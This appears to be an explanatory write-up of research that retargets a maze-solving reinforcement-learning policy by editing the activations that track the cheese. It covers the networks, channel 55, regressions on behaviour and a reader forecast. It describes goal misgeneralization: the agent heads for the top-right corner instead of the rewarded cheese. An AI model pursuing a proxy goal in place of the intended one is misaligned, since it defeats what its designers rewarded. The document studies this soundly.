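# Retargeting a maze-solving policy network by editing its cheese-location activations

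## The maze, the agent and the channels that track the cheese

A policy network is a neural network that takes in a situation, often as a picture, and returns a probability for each available move. In 2023 a group led by Alex Turner examined the inside of one such network, which steers a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that certain numbers inside the network mark where the cheese is. They could often send the mouse to a square they chose by overwriting between one and eleven of those numbers. They call this retargeting.

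The mouse clearly responds when the activations that mark the cheese's location are edited, but it is harder to say whether it finds a route through the walls to the new location or only favours steps in that general direction. A mouse that only favours the direction will arrive if the corridors happen to run that way, while one that finds a route will move away from the target for a while when the corridors require it. The two can look identical in a single successful run, so the answer depends on the layout of the mazes, what training rewarded, and what the network could have computed by the point where the edit is made.

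### The mazes

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can check whether an agent has learned a skill or memorized particular levels. The maze game always uses a grid of 25×25 squares, but the maze itself can be anything from 3×3 to the full 25×25, with solid wall filling the rest. A 3×3 maze sits in the middle of the grid with eleven squares of wall on each side. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The game adds no randomness once a level has begun, so two runs of the same maze differ only because the agent draws its moves from a probability distribution.

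Procgen lays out the corridors with Kruskal's algorithm. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes the generator as starting with separate cells and removing walls at random, but only between regions that are not yet connected, until every cell is connected. The finished maze therefore has no loops, and exactly one direct route joins any two squares.

There is never a second route in these mazes, so a "detour" here is a stretch where the only route bends away from the straight line to its end. Take a 3×3 maze whose corridor is an upside-down U, with the mouse at the bottom of the left arm and the target at the bottom of the right. The target is two squares to the right, behind a wall, but the route takes six steps: two up, two across and two down. A mouse that heads straight for the target tries to move right and hits the wall, while one that follows the route starts by going up, which brings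 it no nearer in a straight line.

The agent can take a wrong turn at a fork. Because the maze has no loops, a wrong turn leads only to dead ends, and the agent has to backtrack. This makes the agent's behavior easier to measure, because at every square exactly one move follows the route to a given target.

However, reaching the goal is weak evidence of navigation when the maze is tiny and the time limit is long. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a 5×5 version of the game, altered to have no dead ends, and found that even an agent moving at random usually reached a goal object before the episode ended at 500 steps.

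### Fifteen networks and one that misgeneralizes

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network that Turner's group used, for their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They distinguish this from a failure of capability generalization, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. In their best-known example, an agent trained on levels of CoinRun, another Procgen game, where the coin always lay at the far right end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the right end and often skipped the coin.

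They also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of the path an agent takes in the new setting. Under the first, the agent pursues a reward function, and the path's probability is averaged over many candidate reward functions. Under the second, the agent is a "device" that follows an arbitrary rule for reacting to its surroundings, and the probability is averaged over many such rules. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

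In a toy grid world, Langosco and colleagues computed both numbers as negative logarithms, so lower means a better fit. Paths that went efficiently to the goal's old position scored 14.1 under the goal-pursuing explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Paths that wandered at random until they stumbled on the old route scored 72 and 69, slightly in favour of the device. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so the maze networks have to be judged by watching their behaviour. The distinction also applies to retargeting. When an edited mouse fails to arrive, the edit may not have changed where it was heading, or the mouse may lack the skill for that route.

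Langosco and colleagues restricted where the cheese could appear in the mazes during training. According to Mini and colleagues, Langosco's group trained 15 networks, numbered n = 1 to 15, and placed the cheese for network n on a random open square within the top-right n×n squares of the maze. (Langosco and colleagues' own plot of region sizes runs to 16.) With n = 1, the cheese was always in the corner, and the resulting agent went to the corner and ignored cheese anywhere else. Larger regions made the agent more likely to go for the cheese wherever it was, but location remained a proxy for cheese until the region was quite large.

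Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away was worth about a tenth less than cheese one step away.

Turner's group chose n = 5 because, they said, this network misgeneralizes, it is too large for a person to understand easily, and anyone can see what a mouse in a maze is doing. It also offers more cheese-seeking to study. The n = 1 and n = 2 networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region, whereas the n = 5 network goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top right in others. Undertraining does not explain this mixture, because when Ulisse Mini, one of the group, retrained a network on the same 5×5 set-up, its average reward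 rose to the maximum and stayed there.

The training set-up matters for the edits. The cheese was always placed in the top-right 5×5 squares, so it could be anywhere in mazes of 5×5 or smaller, but in larger mazes every rewarded journey ended near the top-right corner. Those journeys had many bends, so the agent must have learned to follow corridors that turn away from the corner and come back. It had much less chance to learn to reach, say, the end of a long branch in the bottom right. The network might have learned a general skill of getting to places, or a narrower skill of getting to the top right.

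### From picture to move

At every step, the network receives a 64×64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, including padding, so each square is about two and a half pixels wide. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window across a grid of numbers and computes each output only from the inputs inside the window, using the same weights at every position. A "channel" is one of the grids that the layer outputs, and the numbers in it are activations.

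The layers follow a design called IMPALA, the default in Procgen experiments. Each of its three blocks has one convolution, then a pooling step that halves the width and height of the grid, then two residual blocks. A residual block passes its input through two convolutions and adds the result back to the input. The pooling steps shrink the grid from 64 to 32 to 16 to 8 on a side. After the third block come the dense layers, in which every output depends on every position in the grid. The network uses their output to produce move probabilities and an estimate of future reward, which is used only in training. Procgen uses the same 15 actions for all its games. Many of these are duplicates or do nothing in the maze, so the group summed the outputs for equivalent actions, which left five probabilities.

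The network has no memory, so it returns the same action probabilities for the same image, whether the mouse has just reached a square or has been moving back and forth across it for a hundred steps. An agent with memory could try a branch, find that it is a dead end and avoid it afterwards. This network has only the current image to go on, so if its most likely moves keep the mouse stuck, the mouse escapes only when a less likely move happens to be sampled.

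Turner's group edited the activations after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, with eight convolutions before the edit and seven after it. At that point the network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers, and each channel is still laid out roughly like the maze. The match is approximate because 16 activations span 25 squares in each direction, so each activation corresponds to a patch a little over one and a half squares wide. That is precise enough to pick out a location in a full-sized maze, but a 3×3 maze spans only about two activations in each direction, so an edit there can hardly single out one square.

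Information can travel only a limited distance across the image by the edited layer, because each convolution moves it by one position, though pooling extends its reach. By the group's count, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect 25 of the 256 activations in a channel at that layer, and cheese in the middle can affect 100. Roughly, this means one activation there depends on a window of the maze at most about 15 squares across.

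In a 25×25 maze, no activation at the edited layer can encode the full route from the bottom-left corner to a distant square, because none receives input from the whole route. The remaining convolutions and the dense layers must therefore turn a mark at one end of the maze into a sensible first step at the other. This argument doesn't apply to small mazes, where an activation's window can cover the whole maze.

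Given the same limit, it is unsurprising that a channel marks the cheese. The cheese is a yellow patch in the image, and a network built from small sliding windows will naturally have some channels with activations that appear near the patch and move with it. It is an open question what the later layers do with these activations.

### Channel 55 and ten others

An earlier experiment led the group to these channels. They compared the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. The comparison showed that the cheese affected this layer, but it didn't show how the layer represented the cheese. Mini then built a graphical editor for moving cheese and walls, and Turner built a viewer that redrew the activations as the maze changed.

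Peli Grietzer used the tools to look through the channels that the cheese affected and stopped at channel 55. Its values were positive (around 0.6) at the position of the cheese and negative (usually around −0.2) elsewhere. When the cheese moved left in the editor, the positive patch moved left too.

To find out whether the rest of the network used channel 55, Grietzer set all 256 of its activations to zero and looked at how the agent's move probabilities changed across dozens of mazes. Cheese-seeking weakened reliably but only slightly, and nothing else seemed to change. This shows that the channel has some fairly specific influence on cheese-seeking. But Grietzer inspected plots without a summary statistic, so the test doesn't establish how much of the agent's attraction to cheese depends on the channel.

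The effect would also be slight if other channels carried the same information. Grietzer and Turner went through all 128 channels at the layer and picked out eleven whose high values visibly followed the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues call these the cheese-tracking channels and take their number as a sign that the network represents the cheese redundantly. They print pictures of each channel with the cheese in different places, so readers can check that it tracks the cheese.

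The two researchers chose the eleven channels by eye, with no threshold for how closely a channel had to follow the cheese. They could easily have missed a channel that tracked it faintly or only in one part of the maze, or a representation spread thinly over many channels, so eleven is best read as the number they noticed. Although these channels track the cheese in the same way, they may affect the network's output differently, since later layers can attach different weights to each.

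The positive values seem to be the ones that matter. The next residual block begins with a rectifier, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the −0.2s cannot enter its convolutions. They could still play a role, because the block adds its original input to its output, which carries them to the third IMPALA block. But the visible pattern is a bump of positive numbers at the cheese on a nearly flat background, so an obvious edit is to put a bump somewhere else and see where the mouse goes.

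### What would make it a goal pointer

If the mouse does go there, one explanation is that the bump is a goal pointer, an internal variable that encodes where to go. This variable would feed into route-following machinery, so changing it alone would make the mouse navigate competently to a different place. Much of the interest in the maze agent comes from this possibility.

John Wentworth had proposed using such a variable to align AI systems in his essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His idea, which he called "just retarget the search", was to find the internal process by which a system searches for ways to reach its goal, find the system's own representation of what its designers want, and make that representation the input to the search process. The proposal assumes that trained systems contain a search process general enough to accept a new target, which readers disputed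 in the essay's comments.

Their main objection was that training rewards efficiency, much of which comes from shortcuts tied to one goal. One commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on specialized rules for judging which moves are likely to win. Those rules no longer help if the goal is to hold as many pawns as possible. *the pointer resolution problem*, a later post on the same forum, argues that for each new target, the system would have to relearn the heuristics that made it good at the old one.

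Wentworth answered this objection with a maze example. If a mouse could walk through walls, the distance to any square would be a straight line. This rule of thumb works for every pair of squares, so it belongs to the environment rather than to one goal. The answer holds for search, because a search can use straight-line distance to decide what to try first and then check the walls. But a mouse that followed straight-line distance without checking the walls would behave exactly like the mouse that leans.

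A network can have a goal pointer without doing a search. The definition would also fit a network with a fixed procedure for following corridors, if the procedure took the destination as an input and worked for destinations in general. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a recurrent network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. The maze agent has no recurrence, so it has to work out each step within a fixed stack of layers.

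The two accounts of the mouse make different predictions. If the bump is a goal pointer, an edited mouse should reach squares deep in the side branches about as reliably as squares near the route to the top-right corner, and bends in the corridor should not matter much. If the bump only pulls the mouse in some direction, or if the mouse has learned to follow corridors only toward the top right, edits should work well near that route and less well farther from it. Failures should then cluster where the mouse has to move away from the target to reach it.

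## Where the unedited agent goes

If an edit fails to bring the mouse to a square, it matters whether real cheese there would have brought it. To establish this baseline, Turner's group plotted the unedited agent's move probabilities over whole mazes. They also ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes and recorded whether it reached the cheese.

Each drawing has an arrow on every open square, computed by running the network with the mouse placed there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Following the arrows from the start shows where the mouse tends to end up, without the randomness of a single run. The arrows lose some information, because a mouse that is certain to stay put and a mouse that is equally likely to go left or right both get an arrow of zero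 length.

In several of these drawings, the arrows near the cheese lead to it and the rest lead up and to the right. The distance at which the arrows start leading to the cheese varies a lot. In the maze with seed 89,109 (a seed is the number from which the game generates a maze), they point to the cheese only from right beside it. In another maze, a mouse three squares north of the cheese goes to the top-right corner instead. The group picked these mazes because they were interesting, so the drawings don't show how often the agent behaves this way.

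### Mazes with a decision square

In many mazes, the agent's route doesn't show whether it prefers the cheese or the top-right corner. If the cheese lies on the path to the corner, an agent heading for the corner reaches the cheese anyway. The informative mazes have a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge.

Mini and colleagues drew their 10,000 seeds at random between 0 and a million. They excluded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. The cheese had always been in that region in training, and there it would probably be only a few steps from the fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

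So the agent usually gets cheese outside the training region. But this figure averages over mazes of very different sizes, and in a small maze the cheese can't be far from the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that when the cheese is exactly in the bottom-right corner, the agent succeeds 40% of the time in 15×15 mazes, and its success rate is "extremely low" in 25×25 mazes.

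### Three distances that predict the outcome

The group then used logistic regression to predict from a maze's layout whether the agent would reach the cheese. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of the maze by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A negative coefficient on a distance means that the agent reaches the cheese less often as that distance grows. They fitted the model on 80% of the mazes, tested it on the rest and compared its accuracy with the 71.4% achieved by always predicting success.

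The researchers started with eleven features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the corner and the top-right 5×5 region), measured either in a straight line or along the corridors. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the grid. Six features beat the baseline on their own. All six were distances from the cheese to something else, and all had negative coefficients. The distance from the decision square to the top right predicted nothing by itself by either measure.

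Mini and colleagues kept three of the six for their main analysis:

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right corner | −1.405 | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Path, decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Together, the three features predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, which removes a bit more than a third of the baseline's errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent draws its moves at random and the group ran it only once per maze.

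Most of the predictive power comes from how far the cheese is from the corner. Leaving that feature out lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one, since each can largely substitute for the other. Two of the group's mazes show the effect. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese on the right-hand side of the maze. In the other, it does not go to cheese two squares from its start in the bottom left.

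### How far to trust the signs

The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When features are this strongly correlated, a regression can give one too much weight and compensate with the other, and a coefficient may get the wrong sign. This probably happened in the group's first analysis, which included a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. Its coefficient was positive, which implied that the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. One reader warned that correlated features could produce a misleading sign. Another thought the sign made sense, because a long route to the corner would make the agent more likely to settle for the cheese. The group agreed with the first reader and dropped the feature as an artefact.

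To check the remaining features, they fitted all six predictive ones together on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the three in the table had coefficients that never changed sign. (Mini and colleagues print one of these, for the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese, as +0.523, but the group's original results have −0.523, and their text requires the negative sign.) The path distance from cheese to corner had a negative coefficient when fitted alone but a coefficient of +1.142 when fitted with the other five.

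The group also fitted regressions on 200 random subsets of the features. According to the paper, the three features' coefficients never changed sign there either, although in the group's first count the coefficient for cheese-to-corner distance changed sign a few times.

This check is reasonable but limited. Random splits of the same 5,239 runs overlap heavily, so stable signs show that the result doesn't depend on a handful of mazes, but not that the agent responds to the feature itself rather than to something correlated with it. The group called their procedure non-rigorous and said a statistician had told them that no quick rigorous method suited the problem.

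Hand-edited mazes give better evidence about cause than the run data. When the group lengthened the corridor from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances fixed, the agent became far less likely to set off towards the cheese. In the run data, distant cheese might go uneaten even if the agent "wanted" it just as much, because a longer route gives a randomly moving agent more chances to go wrong. The hand-edited mazes avoid this problem because the group measured only the first move at the decision square.

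Mini and colleagues are confident that path distance matters, and that the cheese's distance from the corner does too. They are much less sure about the straight-line distance from the decision square, because mazes that isolate it are hard to build and the few they made gave mixed results. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, which otherwise reproduced the findings, leaving this feature out did not reduce accuracy. They first presented its effect as a headline result and later backed away from that. Their main text still states that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, which is a stronger claim than their appendix supports.

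### The same pattern in other networks

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on the 13 networks that Langosco's group had trained with cheese regions of different sizes, from n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each network. The coefficients for the cheese-to-corner distance and the path distance from the decision square were negative in all 13. The coefficient for the third, doubtful feature was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

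The n = 15 network shows the corner effect about as strongly as the others, even though its training cheese could be anywhere in mazes of 15×15 or smaller. It reaches cheese less often when the cheese is far from the corner.

The coefficient sizes deserve little weight. For the n = 5 network, this smaller sample gave −0.348 for path distance and −0.745 for straight-line distance from the decision square, but the two were nearly equal in the main analysis.

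The group also plotted how often the agent found the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical offset from the corner, without fitting a regression. The plots covered 10,000 random mazes with a decision square. The agent always succeeded when the cheese was in the 5×5 patch at the corner, as expected from its training. Its success rate fell as the cheese moved farther out, though not linearly. Small offsets occur in mazes of every size but large ones only in big mazes, so the plots mix the effects of distance and maze size. The data also thin out, with just 35 mazes in the sparsest 5×5 block of offsets.

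A reader found it odd that the cheese's position matters, since a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere. The group replied that, by that reasoning, the mouse's habit of going to the top right should be just as surprising. The architecture allows both, because the dense layers at the end have separate weights for each position in the grid.

### The dead end in seed 0

In some mazes, the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the top-right corner, the two places it has seemed drawn to so far. The group also thought it was drawn to those two places, and for a while treated these mazes as exceptions. One of them was seed 0, the maze they used most. Turner shows the arrows for this maze converging on a dead end on the right-hand side, well below the corner. The mouse settles there without reaching the cheese or the top-right 5×5 region.

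The group found the same thing in several other mazes. Nobody seems to have counted how many, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes such cases as very rare. The regression can't show how common they are because it records only whether the mouse reached the cheese. The 28.6% of runs in which it didn't therefore include both those where the mouse went to the corner and those where it got stuck somewhere else.

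The pull towards the corner also depends on the walls. Grietzer noticed that the agent heads for the top right more readily when the highest reachable square there is closer to the absolute corner, and Turner found that opening a corridor to that corner strengthened the pull. "Go to the top-right corner" therefore only roughly describes what the network learned. It might be closer to a preference for going up and right, which usually, but not always, leads to the corner.

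### What this means for judging an edit

The unedited mouse often doesn't go to cheese in the bottom right of a large maze. If an experimenter edits the cheese-tracking channels to mark a square there and the mouse goes to the top right instead, the edit may still have had the same effect as real cheese. Mini and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that the edited network sometimes fails to go to the marked location, just as the unedited one sometimes fails to go to the cheese.

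The fair comparison for an edit is therefore real cheese on the same square. If the edit fails to draw the agent there but real cheese would have succeeded, the edit imitates cheese poorly. If both fail, the cause must be how the rest of the network uses the cheese's location.

Successes should also be compared with the unedited agent's behavior, because the mouse tends to go up and to the right with or without an edit. If it reaches a target square near the top-right path, it might have passed through that square anyway.

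The behavioural data don't show whether the agent doesn't go to distant cheese because it prefers not to or because it lacks the skill. In the hand-edited mazes, its first move changes with the length of the route to the cheese. Either a preference or an inability to trace long routes would produce this behaviour.

### One objective or several

Mini and colleagues read the regression as evidence that the agent has several goals whose influence depends on the context. They argue that if the agent chose between the cheese and the corner at random, features of the maze wouldn't predict its choice. This rules out random choice but not a single fixed objective, which would also make the agent predictable.

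The group's case against a single objective draws on shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning gives an agent separate influences on its decisions ("shards"), each most active in situations like those in which it earned reward. In training, the mouse earned reward by moving towards cheese that was nearby and close to the corner. A cheese shard should therefore weaken as the cheese gets farther from the mouse or from the corner, which roughly matches the regression results.

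The simplest rival explanation is that the agent assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discounts each by the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance should then make no difference to where the agent goes once path distance is accounted for. Before the project began, Turner's group used shard theory to predict that it would make a difference. The prediction held in their first analysis, but it concerns the distance from the decision square to the cheese, whose effect is the least certain of the three.

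The arrow drawings are harder to reconcile with the rival explanation. Suppose the agent discounts at the training rate of 0.999 per step. Each step towards the decision square brings it equally closer to the cheese and the corner, so its preference between them can't change. Beyond the fork, each step towards the corner changes the ratio of the two discounted values by only about 0.2%. Such an agent would change its preference partway only if it had been almost indifferent from the start, yet in seed 89,109 the arrows turn towards the cheese only from right beside it. A much steeper discount would fit that maze better, and the network may not have learned the training rate.

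The group also proposed a fixed objective that might explain the two well-supported effects. The agent would receive some value on every turn for being near the top right, and a constant value for sharing a square with the cheese. It would discount the future and wouldn't know that eating the cheese ends the episode. They doubted this would hold up in a numerical comparison, but said models of this kind deserved fair consideration.

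One commenter objected that the whole pattern might come from an easy training task. The commenter argued that with slightly more varied training, such as cheese in 25 squares scattered over the maze, the agent would almost always find the cheese and the conflict between goals would disappear. The commenter also expected that as agents improve, the best description of them would be that they pursue one goal.

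A member of the group answered that the network was not too weak for its task, since a network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Even the n = 15 agent sometimes went to the corner. But he agreed that scattering the cheese would probably produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether this agent is a good model of more capable ones than about the agent itself.

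The number of goals matters for retargeting because the cheese-tracking channels may serve only one of them. If so, editing those channels would change where the agent looks for cheese but not its attraction to the top right, and the agent would reach the new square only where its cheese-seeking outweighed that attraction.

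## Edits in single mazes

After Grietzer found channel 55, Turner guessed that moving its positive activations would move the mouse. The group usually wrote down predictions before an experiment, but Turner was too eager to wait, so there is no record of how well he expected the edit to work. When he raised a single activation in the channel, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze, but the edit failed for some squares and in some entire mazes.

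### Clamping one activation

To send the mouse to a chosen square, the experimenter:

1. picks a target square on the 25×25 game grid;
2. finds the cell at the same relative position in channel 55's 16×16 grid;
3. gives the network the ordinary image of the maze and lets it compute as far as the edited layer;
4. overwrites the activation in that cell with +5.5 and leaves the other 32,767 activations at the layer alone;
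5. lets the remaining layers run and draws a move from the resulting probabilities;
6. repeats steps 3 to 5 on the new image after every move.

The network has no memory, so the experimenter must repeat the edit at every move. The experimenter clamps the same cell throughout the run because the cell's position depends on the target, not the mouse.

Mini and colleagues describe the mapping from the game grid to the channel's grid as linear, which amounts to multiplying by 16/25, or 0.64. For example, in a 13×13 maze, which has six squares of padding on every side, a target in the maze's 13th column from the left and 5th row from the top is in column 19 and row 11 of the game grid. The centre of that square is 18.5 squares from the left edge and 10.5 from the top. Multiplying by 0.64 gives 11.84 and 6.72, so the activation to clamp is in the channel's 12th column and 7th row.

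The same calculation gives the same cell for the target, the square to its left, the square above it, and the square diagonally up and to the left. The edit therefore can't target any one of these four squares separately, and some of them may be wall. Elsewhere on the grid, a cell may match only one or two squares.

A red dot in the group's pictures marks the place in the maze that corresponds to the clamped cell. The dot is not part of the network's input. The real cheese stays in the input image, so channel 55 has high values in two places, while the other ten cheese-tracking channels still mark only the cheese.

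Real cheese gives a value of about 0.6 in channel 55, so +5.5 is roughly nine times the usual peak. Mini and colleagues tried a range of values in the maze with seed 0 and chose +5.5 by hand because it worked better than smaller values. That maze also appears in their demonstrations, so results in other mazes are a fairer test of the edit. The large value also makes failures harder to interpret, because the later layers probably never received anything like +5.5 from this channel in training and may not treat it simply as very strong evidence of cheese.

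### From the edited cell to a move

The clamped value, +5.5, is positive, so it passes through the ReLU at the start of the next residual block. Two convolutions then mix it with neighbouring activations from all 128 channels, so it can affect cells up to two away in every direction. The block's skip connection also carries the +5.5 forward unchanged, along with the channel's negative values.

The third IMPALA block starts with a convolution that has no rectifier before it, so channel 55's negative values could first make a difference there. Pooling then shrinks the grid to 8×8, and four more convolutions each spread the edit's influence one cell further, until it can affect nearly the whole grid. The later convolutions could therefore combine a mark at one end of the maze with the walls and the mouse at the other, even before the dense layers combine information from the whole grid, but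 the architecture alone doesn't show whether they learned to do this.

To see whether the negative values mattered, the group replaced all 256 activations in channel 55, setting the target cell to +5.6 and every other cell to the usual background value of −0.2. This worked about as well as changing the single cell. The main side effect was that the real cheese seemed slightly less attractive, presumably because the edit had erased its patch of positive values from the channel.

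This is decent evidence that the edit needs only one high value on a flat background and doesn't depend on any fine pattern in the rest of the channel. It also fits the earlier finding that setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakens cheese-seeking, since in both cases the other ten channels still mark the real cheese. But Mini and colleagues judged the comparison by eye and gave no figures. They also tried multiplying the whole channel by −1 and setting only its negative values to zero. They called these edits interesting but did not report the results.

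### Other channels

Clamping a cell in channel 88 had much the same effect as clamping one in channel 55. Channel 42 seemed to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner, and the group said they didn't know how to use it reliably.

Ulisse Mini used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each internal value contributes to a network's output, and found further signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 quite differently. A member of the group proposed that each channel starts a slightly different cheese-seeking computation, which takes effect under slightly different conditions. That would explain why two channels can follow the cheese equally well and still steer the mouse differently.

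Channel 42 also provides a partial control for the main edit. Editing it doesn't steer the mouse around the maze as editing channel 55 does, so a very large value at this layer evidently doesn't attract the mouse in every channel. A better control would clamp the same value in channels that don't track the cheese at all, but the group did not publish one for this edit.

The group could also edit several channels together. The values they settled on were:

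| Channels edited | Value at the target cell |
|---|---|
| 55 | +5.5 |
| 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113 | +2.3 |
| All eleven | +1.0 |

The middle set, which Mini and colleagues call the "effective" channels, leaves out 7, 42, 44 and 99. The value per channel falls as the number of channels rises, as one would expect if the later layers combine the evidence from all of them. When only channel 55 is edited, the other ten don't indicate cheese at the target, so channel 55 may need a much larger value to compensate. The eleven-channel edit is also less exaggerated, since +1.0 is not far above the 0.6 that real cheese produces in channel 55. It scored slightly better than the single-channel edit in the later test on 100 mazes.

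The mouse often moves sensibly when channel 55 marks a different cheese location from the other ten channels. This makes it unlikely that its basic ability to follow corridors depends on all eleven channels marking the same location. Mini and colleagues point out that the channels didn't have to be this easy to edit. If the mouse had used the cheese's location to work out where the top-right corner was, marking the cheese on the left in channel 55 and on the right in channel 88 might have badly damaged its ability to get around the maze.

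### What the pictures show

Mini and colleagues' main illustration of the single-activation edit has four panels, each with a different target marked by a red dot. The mouse ignores the real cheese and goes to the dot in three panels, but doesn't reach it in the fourth. Only the clamped number differs from an ordinary run, so any change in the move probabilities must come from the edit. One clear success is enough to show that the later layers respond to this activation and that changing it can redirect the mouse.

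Reaching the target doesn't by itself show whether the mouse found a route or only tended to move towards the target. Better evidence of route-finding comes from cases where the route turns away from the target for several squares and the mouse still takes it, but a handful of pictures contains few of these.

Further examples in the paper show the agent's most probable path after an edit. This removes the randomness of a single run, but it also hides the size of the edit's effect. An edit that raises the chance of taking the correct turn from 10% to 40% may leave the drawn path unchanged, while one that raises it from 48% to 52% may send the path somewhere completely different.

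These further examples cover 15 mazes, with seeds from 0 to 192. The group clamped the same cells as in the main illustration, again at +5.5, in other mazes of the same size. This is a harder test than the illustration because they didn't choose convenient targets for each maze. The same position may be a short walk from the start in one maze and at the end of a long side branch in another.

The seeds also don't look hand-picked. Three of them appear elsewhere in the paper as 13×13 mazes, so all 15 should be that size. The game has twelve maze sizes. If these are about equally common, around 16 of the first 193 seeds should give 13×13 mazes, so the group may have taken the seeds of that size in order.

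The edit moved the most probable path in some mazes but not in others. When it failed, the mouse tended to go to the top right as usual, particularly if the target was far from the top-right path. Mini and colleagues don't count the successes, so the examples show that failures are common enough to find easily but don't give a success rate.

### Three mazes nobody picked

The animation that opens the group's first account of the work shows the mouse following the red dot around a maze. Mini and colleagues say that they chose the animation "to look cool" and that some positions are harder to steer the mouse towards. They also show seeds 0 and 60. In seed 0, the edit worked reliably for targets in the top half of the maze but less well for those in the bottom half.

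The successes in seed 0 are more informative than they would be in most mazes, because the unedited mouse settles well below the corner and would not usually end up at a target near the top. However, the group also tuned the size of the edit on this maze.

To give a less flattering sample, the group generated three seeds at random and posted the first three results, using the edit to all eleven channels:

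- For seed 45,720, they posted the animation without comment.
- They described seed 45,874 as not "very retargetable".
- Seed 72,660 is a larger maze, and they thought it seemed to allow more retargeting.

The edit clearly fell short in one of the three mazes, which usefully tempers the impression left by the opening animation, but three mazes are too few to establish how often the edit works. Suppose each maze either responds to the edit or doesn't. If 90% of mazes responded, a random sample of three would include at least one failure about a quarter of the time. If only 30% responded, it would include two or more successes about a fifth of the time.

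When the group later measured 100 mazes, their average score fell as the mazes got larger. The remark about a single maze, seed 72,660, could mislead readers into concluding that larger mazes are easier to edit, perhaps because the cells can pick out locations more precisely.

### The forecast

Shortly before the group published these results, Turner (TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong) invited readers to guess them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He promised to publish the findings whether or not they were impressive. That promise reduces the worry that the public hears only about projects that worked, but it doesn't affect which mazes the group chose to illustrate.

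One question was whether the group could "easily" edit the network to go to "a range of maze destinations" in at least 75% of randomly generated mazes. Readers gave a probability that this was possible by hand-editing at most 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the activations, and some also gave a probability that it wasn't possible at all. Six readers answered with numbers:

| Reader | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Not possible |
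|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 75% |
| B | 35% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| D | 40% | 62% | 65% | 80% | 20% |
| E | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% | no answer |
| F | 1% | 10% | 30% | 90% | no answer |

The rows aren't fully comparable. B and D, who were the most optimistic about small edits, answered an earlier version of the question that didn't mention 75% of mazes. A had talked to the team about the results and tried to answer as if that hadn't happened. F's answer is undated and may have come after the results.

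Nobody gave the smallest edits, the kind the group used, more than a 40% chance of working. The edited layer has 32,768 activations. The single-activation edit changes about 0.003% of them, which is under the 0.01% limit, and the eleven-channel edit changes about 0.03%, which is under the 0.1% limit. TurnTrout doesn't specify which activations to count. As a share of the whole network's activations, both edits would probably be below 0.01%.

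The published data don't settle the rest of the question. That would require defining a range of destinations, deciding what counts as reaching one, and counting the mazes that pass. The group's measurements on 100 mazes average the probabilities along routes and don't give the share of mazes in which the edit works. The answer is probably yes if a few squares near the top-right path count as a range, but the examples above suggest that it is no if the destinations have to be spread over the whole maze. Turner later confirmed that the group didn't have answers to all of the forecast questions. He had included some unanswered ones so that readers couldn't easily guess what the group had found.

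Another reader was 80% confident that the group could send the mouse anywhere in very small mazes by editing less than 10% of the activations. For very large mazes, the reader was 75% confident that no easy edit of that size would get the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner at least a third of the time. The reader set the time limit at the average number of steps the mouse takes to reach cheese in the top right.

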